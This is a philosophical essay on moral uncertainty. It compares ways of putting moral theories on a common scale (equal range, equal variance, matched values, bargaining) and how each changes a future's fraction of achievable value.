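Forethought's 99.99th percentile gives some protection against this problem, because a future that nobody would choose may be too unlikely to set the top of P's scale. No method is likely to avoid the problem completely. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that any method of combining theories on a common scale depends on such irrelevant alternatives, unless it lets one theory decide everything or can choose an outcome when another is better on one theory and worse on none.

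Equal range has one advantage over methods based on averages. If someone describes a single option as two, such as flipping a switch to the left and flipping it to the right, the best and worst values stay the same. An average over options would change unless each of the two descriptions were given less weight. However, equal range requires a best and a worst option. The total view has neither if we consider every conceivable world, but it usually has both if we consider only feasible futures.

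### A larger universe

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main objection to these rules starts from the 1920s discovery that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, this makes the best feasible future better by the same factor. If that future must still have a value of 1, the value of everything else on that view must shrink to less than a billionth of what it was.

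Suppose someone must choose between two projects whose effects are already known. Project A would settle a million more stars. This is valuable on an unbounded view but adds almost nothing on a bounded view, where value is already close to its ceiling. Project B would make life on Earth slightly better, which is worth 10⁻⁸ on the bounded view and practically nothing on the unbounded one. The number of stars within reach before the discovery is made up, and was chosen to give a round factor of a billion.

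| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 10¹³ | 10²² |
| Value of project A on the unbounded view | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Value of project B on the bounded view | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Credence in the unbounded view needed to favour A | 9% | 99.999999% |

With equal credence in both views, project A is ten times as good as project B before the discovery, but B is 100 million times as good as A afterwards. Neither project has changed, and neither involves the newly discovered galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it absurd that an unbounded view becomes irrelevant to a decision because the universe is bigger than people thought.

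The objection also applies if we equalize the distance from worst to best or from worst to extinction, because a larger universe also makes the worst feasible future worse. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* notes that a related method similarly gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

The discovery does not affect choices about the whole future in the same way. If an act raises the chance of the best feasible future by one percentage point, and the only other possible outcome is extinction, the act is worth 0.01 on both views before and after the discovery. The unbounded view loses weight only in choices whose effects stay the same size while the best future grows.

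We could avoid the problem by keeping the old exchange rate between the views. After the discovery, the best feasible future would then be worth a billion on the unbounded view and still 1 on each bounded view. Projects A and B would keep their original values, but common-sense utopia in Forethought's three-view example would score about 1.6 ÷ 1,000,000,002, or 0.00000016%, instead of 53%. The two bounded views would still have two thirds of the credence but almost no effect on the score. Someone who finds that result fanatical has a reason to accept the original rule despite its problem.

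### Reading the average as an expected score

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a defence of giving unbounded views little weight. In this defence, people decide how much each view should count in each possible world before they know which world they live in. Someone representing an unbounded view would trade influence in a world like ours for influence in worlds where people could create far more value, perhaps an infinite amount. The unbounded view would then have very little influence here.

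This explains why the weight might be low, but not why it should fall when our own universe turns out to be larger. If anything, the weight should rise under the bargain, because the representative would want more influence in a world with a billion times more resources.

A better defence is that the average is an expected score. Suppose someone will learn tomorrow which of Forethought's three views is true. They will then find that common-sense utopia achieves either 0.01% or 80% of the best feasible value, so their expected score today should be 53.3%. This does not require a common unit, because each fraction compares two differences in value on the same theory. Similarly, a student's marks of 90% in history and 50% in physics average 70%, even if a point in one exam can't be compared with a point in the other. When astronomers discover a larger universe, the unbounded part of the score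 should fall, since the same society now achieves a smaller share of what is possible.

The defence justifies reporting a score, but not choosing acts that maximize it. A student who cared only about average marks would study whichever subject was easiest to gain marks in, however little it mattered. Likewise, someone who maximized the expected score would abandon project A for project B when the universe turned out to be larger, because improving life on Earth would now be a much easier way to raise the average.

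## Equal variance, shared units and the denial that theories can be compared

An average of fractions gives every moral theory the same amount to gain between extinction and the best feasible future. Someone who thinks more is at stake on some theories than on others needs another way to put the theories' values into common units. The choice of method can change a future's score by a factor of more than a thousand.

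### Two meanings of "expected fraction"

Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories, and extinction is worth 0 on both. On the first theory, some future is worth 0.1 units and the best feasible future is worth 1,000. On the second, the same future is worth 0.8 units and the best feasible future is worth 1. The future achieves 0.01% of the achievable value on the first theory and 80% on the second, so its average fraction is about 40%. But its expected value is (0.1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.45 units, and the expected value of the baseline is (1,000 + 1) ÷ 2 = 500.5 units, so it achieves only about 0.09% of the baseline's expected value.

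Either figure could be called the "expected fraction". The average weights each theory by its credence, while the ratio weights each theory by its credence multiplied by the amount at stake, so the first theory gets 1,000 times as much weight as the second. The ratio therefore depends on the units. If the first theory's unit were 1,000 times as large, the future would be worth 0.0001 out of 1 on that theory, and the ratio would be 40%, the same as the average. If the unit were a million times as large, the ratio would be 80%.

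Uncertainty about facts does not cause this problem, because a single theory measures all the value in the same unit. Suppose someone is sure of one theory but does not know whether the universe allows 1,000 units of value or only 1. One act would add 100 units if the limit is 1,000, and another would add 0.5 units if the limit is 1. With equal odds, the first act raises the expected fraction of achievable value by 5 percentage points and the second by 25. But the first adds 50 units of expected value and the second only 0.25, so the first is clearly better.

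The same difficulty appears in the two-envelopes problem, a probability puzzle. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, and a player picks one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as the player's. The average of those two amounts is 1.25 times what the player has, so the player should apparently swap. By the same reasoning, the player should then swap back. The mistake is to average the ratios as if the amount in the player's envelope were a fixed unit.

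Brian Tomasik describes a moral version in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. They think it equally likely that all animals count the same and that animals count in proportion to their neurons. For simplicity, Tomasik uses an old estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. The two elephants are then worth either 2 humans or half a human, an average of 1.25, which favours sparing the elephants. But the human is worth either half as much as the two elephants or twice as much, which also averages 1.25 and favours sparing the human.

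If the only question were how much pleasure an elephant's brain produces, the known human amount would provide a fixed unit, and the first calculation would be right. Tomasik argues that two moral views share no such unit. Multiplying every value on one view by 1,000 changes none of that view's recommendations, but it can reverse the verdict reached by combining the two.

The fraction of achievable value has the same weakness. In the example of the two theories, the best feasible future is 10,000 times as good as the other future on the first theory and 1.25 times as good on the second. These ratios average about 5,001. Converting that average back into a fraction gives 0.02%, although the fractions themselves average 40%.

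Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy met this problem when deciding how to divide money between helping humans and helping farm animals. On one view, improving a chicken's life is worth at least 1% of improving a human's, and on the other it is worth nothing. If a human life is the unit, 10% credence in the first view makes a chicken worth at least 0.1% of a human, which is enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. If a chicken's life is the unit, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so even 10% credence in the second view is enough to favour humans. Karnofsky finds the human unit more intuitive, because more seems to be at stake if animals count, but he knows of no clear principle for choosing it.

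Ratios can mislead even when the units are clear. *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* describes a case where animal welfare work has an even chance of doing 500 times as much good as global health work, but global health still has the higher expected value because the difference in good done is larger when global health does more. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* defends a project that estimates animals' welfare by averaging across theories, arguing that Tomasik's objection does not apply to the project's method. One possible defence of such averages is that people know their own experiences directly, so a familiar human pain can serve as the fixed amount for comparison.

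### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to give every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread around their average. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of options and a probability for each.
2. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the options' values on each theory.
3. Subtract the mean from each value and divide by the standard deviation. Statisticians call the result a z-score.
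4. Multiply each theory's z-scores by its credence and add them up.

The table applies this to four kinds of theory that they discuss, with invented values for ten equally likely options.

| Theory | Values of the ten options | Standard deviation | Best minus worst, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | five at 0, five at 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Outlier | one at 0, eight at 0.5, one at 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
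| Top-heavy | one at 0, nine at 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Bottom-heavy | nine at 0, one at 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

All four theories have values from 0 to 1, so a rule of equal ranges would leave them as they are. Equal variance divides each theory's values by its standard deviation, which leaves the bipolar theory with less than half the range of the outlier theory. This reduces the advantage that equal ranges give to bipolar theories, such as an absolute ban on lying. Equal variance also treats the top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories alike, as it should, since one is the other upside down. A rule that equalized the distance from the mean to the best option would count the top-heavy theory's differences nine times as much, because that distance is 0.1 for the top-heavy theory and 0.9 for the bottom-heavy one.

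Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give two arguments that equal variance gives theories an equal say. In one, they measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from the nearest assignment that gives every option the same value. Equal variance follows if they treat the values as coordinates of a point and measure distance in a straight line, which they favour because it treats every direction alike. Measuring distance by the sum of the gaps on each option would instead equalize theories' average distance from the median.

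The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose that nobody knows how credence will be divided between theories, and one theory then gains a tiny amount. If influence means the chance that this extra credence changes the decision, the right rule equalizes the average gap between pairs of options. If influence also includes how much better the new outcome is on that theory, the right rule equalizes variance. The argument's proponents consider the second definition more natural, because when a decision hardly matters on a theory, choosing against that theory loses little value by its standards.

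### Variance over which outcomes?

If the probabilities in the first step were people's current beliefs, the exchange rate between theories would change whenever they learned something, and they might regret choices for that reason alone. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore use a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities that person would assign before having any evidence. News that the universe is larger than expected then leaves the units unchanged, which avoids the main objection to equal ranges. But on some accounts of probability, a person's prior is just a fact about their psychology. Two people could then agree on the evidence and on their credence in every theory, but still give the same future different scores.

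The variance may also be infinite. Suppose the prior gives a future worth 1.5 units a probability of 1/2, one worth 1.5² units a probability of 1/4, one worth 1.5³ units a probability of 1/8, and so on. The average value is 3 units, but the variance is infinite because the squared values grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would reduce every difference in value on this theory to zero, so the theory would have no influence.

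Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, had to choose which outcomes to use when calculating variance, because they were training software agents to act on several moral theories at once. They average the variance over the situations an agent encounters under its own policy, so a change in the agent's behaviour can change the weight of the theories that guide it.

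A deeper objection is that more may really be at stake on some theories than on others. Suppose only human welfare counts on one view, while human and animal welfare both count on another. If animal welfare varies independently of human welfare and has 99 times its variance, the second view has 100 times the variance of the first, and so ten times the standard deviation. Equalizing the two variances would then make a benefit to a human count a tenth as much on the second view as on the first. This is hard to accept, since the views appear to differ only about animals.

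Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree about whether giving theories an equal say has any bearing on how they really compare. But they suggest that a person might adjust the scales even if the true comparison were known, to stop one theory from dominating their decisions. In their example, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life is worth the same on both theories, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing about 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should refuse to lie even to save everyone on Earth.

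### Matching what theories share

One can also compare two theories by finding something that has the same value on both, instead of comparing their overall spreads. MacAskill and Moorhouse try this with their three utilitarian views. They give suffering the same value on the unbounded view and the view that limits only goodness, because suffering adds up in the same way on both. They also give the ceiling on goodness the same value on the view that limits only goodness and the view that limits both goodness and badness, because these two views have the same ceiling. These two matches put all three views on one scale.

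In the example, if the ceiling is worth 1 unit, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on the view with no lower limit, and so must be worth −10,000 on the unbounded view too. On the unbounded view, the best feasible future is as far above extinction as the worst is below it, so it is worth 10,000. "Common-sense utopia", the happy society that never leaves the solar system, is worth 0.0001 as much, which is 1 unit, compared with 0.8 on the other two views. The three views therefore give a small utopia nearly the same value, but their values for the best future differ by a factor of 10,000.

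*Beyond Existential Risk* also considers fixing the units with a single ordinary event, such as a stubbed toe. Every theory would then assign the same size to the difference in value between the actual world and an otherwise identical world in which someone stubbed their toe today.

The result depends on where the actual world falls on the bounded view's scale. Suppose *n* stars of flourishing are worth *n* on one view and *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) on another. If the world is almost empty, a small harm is equally bad on both views, and the best future, with 10²² stars, is worth 10²² on the first and about 1 on the second. If the world already contains nine stars of flourishing, the same harm is a hundredth as bad on the bounded view as on the first, so making it equally bad on both means multiplying every value on the bounded view by 100.

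Fixing units by ordinary outcomes can also make the baseline infinite. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares views on how much better the best uses of resources are than typical ones. Suppose someone has 90% credence that the best uses are 10 times as good, 9% that they are 1,000 times as good, 0.9% that they are 100,000 times as good, and so on. If typical uses have the same value on every view, these possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 times that value to the expected value of the best use. Each further term is ten times the last, so the sum has no limit, and any future of finite expected value scores 0% by the ratio of expected values.

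### One gamble, several verdicts

Forethought's choice between a safety-focused and an upside-focused option shows how much the method matters. The first will probably lead to common-sense utopia, while the second has a 70% chance of leading to the best feasible future but risks extinction and dystopia. The table applies the rule that sets the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0 on every view, again with dystopia as the worst feasible future.

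| View (credence of one third each) | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.05009 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

The upside-focused option loses only because dystopia scores −10,000 on the last view. Other methods bring that figure closer to zero or increase the gains on the unbounded view.

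The next table puts the combined values on a scale where extinction scores 0% and the best feasible future scores 100%. It includes equal variance twice, each time with a different invented prior. Prior A assigns a probability of 1% to the best feasible future and 1% to the worst. Prior B assigns 10% to the best and 0.1% to the worst. Both divide the remaining probability equally between common-sense utopia and extinction.

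| What every view has in common | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 53% | −33,270% | 53% |
| Distance from worst to best | 41% | 50% | 40% |
| Variance, prior A | 23% | 49% | 20% |
| Variance, prior B | 35% | 4% | 33% |
| Matched suffering and ceilings | 5% | 50% | 0.026% |

The upside-focused option comes out ahead in three rows and behind in two. Prior B is more optimistic, yet it favours the safety-focused option. It makes dystopia rarer, which lowers the standard deviation on the view with no lower limit from 995 to 316, so each unit of suffering on that view counts about three times as much. Forethought's calculation, which uses different assumptions, puts the safety-focused option slightly ahead under equal variance and the upside-focused option far ahead when the views are matched in pairs.

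The last column matters most for the fraction of achievable value. Common-sense utopia is mostly great by the first method, but has only about one part in 4,000 of the achievable value by the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse cautiously conclude that, on the most plausible methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on unbounded views than on bounded ones. That would lower the score of a small utopia, but it does not determine by how much.

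These methods also assume that credences stay the same from one future to the next. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that if credences can shift with context, a broad class of rules will sometimes rank one option above another that is better on every theory. Suppose future X achieves 30% of the achievable value on theory P and 80% on theory Q, while future Y achieves 40% and 90%. Y is better on both theories. But if we judge each future by its own inhabitants' moral beliefs, and people in X would believe Q while people in Y would believe P, then X scores 80% and Y scores 40%.

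### The case against any comparison

Some philosophers think that all these methods are meant to measure something that does not exist. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that weighing a loss on one theory against a gain on another is meaningless, and that people should act on the theory most likely to be right. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a similar position in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). Broome thinks theories can almost never be compared, because each one values a change in population in its own units.

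Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argues that the search for a theory of choice under moral uncertainty is doomed. He thinks the reasons for wanting such a theory apply only to uncertainty about facts. A doctor who prescribes a poisonous pill is excused if she had no way of finding out that it was poisonous. But moral truths are accessible in principle, and ignorance of them arguably excuses no one. If Hedden is right, the future in the two-theory example achieves either 0.01% or 80% of the achievable value, depending on which theory is true, and there is no question of how to combine the two figures.

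The sceptics' case is strongest for theories with little in common, such as a utilitarian theory and a Kantian one, and weaker for theories that differ on a single point. Jacob Ross (2006), in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*, argued that some comparisons are much more plausible than others. If two theories differ only about animals, it is natural to suppose that human welfare matters equally on both. Christian Tarsney (2018) developed this approach in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*. He looks for classes of theories that share enough principles to allow exact comparisons, and accepts that very different theories may remain incomparable. On this approach, two versions of utilitarianism with different ceilings could share a baseline, but there might be no way to include a religious view in the average.

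Another reply infers the exchange rate between theories from people's choices. Suppose someone must choose between two futures. One is the best feasible future according to theory P but no better than extinction according to theory Q, and the other is best according to Q but no better than extinction according to P. They judge the two choices equally reasonable when their credence is 20% in P and 80% in Q. The stakes on P must then be four times those on Q, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. With this exchange rate and equal credences, a future that achieves 0.01% of the best feasible value on P and 80% on Q has (4 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 5, or 16%, of the expected achievable value.

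A sceptic can object that this is circular, since people wanted the exchange rate to work out what to choose. Stefan Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, accepts that comparisons do not exist independently of people who are uncertain, but thinks they result from ideally reasonable deliberation about what to do given that uncertainty. One clear judgement can then set the units for many unclear ones, but people who deliberate equally well may arrive at different exchange rates, and so at different fractions.

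### Rules that need no common unit

Following one's favourite theory is the simplest way to avoid comparing theories, and it still gives a fraction, calculated on that theory alone. But in the two-theory example, this fraction jumps from 0.01% to 80% when credence in the second theory rises from 49% to 51%. The rule also ignores precautions that require little sacrifice. The Happier Lives Institute discusses a diner choosing between tofu and foie gras. If animal suffering matters, only the tofu is permissible, and if it doesn't, both are. The tofu seems the appropriate choice, but the rule allows a diner who is 60% sure that animal suffering doesn't matter to eat the foie gras.

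A related rule is to choose the option most likely to be the best. In Forethought's gamble, the safety-focused option is better on two of the three views, so it wins with two thirds of the credence, whatever the units. The rule picks an option but gives no fraction, because it does not measure how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, reject both rules and argue that the amount at stake should matter as well as the probabilities.

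In the moral parliament that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate. Tomasik prefers this to averaging. If someone thinks a chicken might count either two thirds or a tenth as much as a human, Tomasik would let a faction for each view bargain and divide the resources between projects, instead of using the average of 0.38.

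Karnofsky's plan to divide Open Philanthropy's money into separate budgets works in a similar way. Suppose a $100 million animal budget could improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, while the best human charities improve one year of human life for every $500. Then a rare chance arises to improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. If a year of chicken life counts 0.5% as much as a year of human life, spending on chickens still does more good, equivalent to improving 5 human years per dollar rather than 2. But taking the chance would bring 1,000 times the human budget's usual return and use only 1% of the animal budget. Supporters of both views could agree in advance to take such chances wherever they arise.

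Bargaining can also miss good compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman tested a system in which each theory gets an equal number of votes, weighted by credence, and casts them strategically. If two options score 10 and 0 on one theory and 0 and 10 on another, each theory may put all its votes on the option it scores highest. A third option that scores 9 on both then cannot win. The system can also give a theory with little at stake as much influence as one with a great deal at stake.

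None of these negotiations directly produces a fraction, but John Nash's solution, a standard theory of bargaining, could supply one. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over what happens if they fail to agree. Changing one party's units multiplies every product by the same amount, so the units do not affect which outcome is chosen. If disagreement results in extinction and both theories have equal credence, one could score a future by the square root of the product of its two fractions. A future that achieves 0.01% on one theory and 80% on the other would score √(0.0001 × 0.8), or about 0.9%.

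This score needs no common unit, but it can rank a gamble above both of its possible outcomes, which is impossible if a gamble's value is its expected value. Suppose the best future on each theory is no better than extinction on the other. Both futures score 0%, but an even chance of either achieves 50% on each theory and so scores 50%. The score also depends on what each party would get without a deal. Suppose each party would instead control half of the resources, and value on the first theory is proportional to resources. The first party would then be guaranteed 500 of its theory's 1,000 units without a deal, so the future worth 0.1 units would be a loss and the square root would have no meaning.
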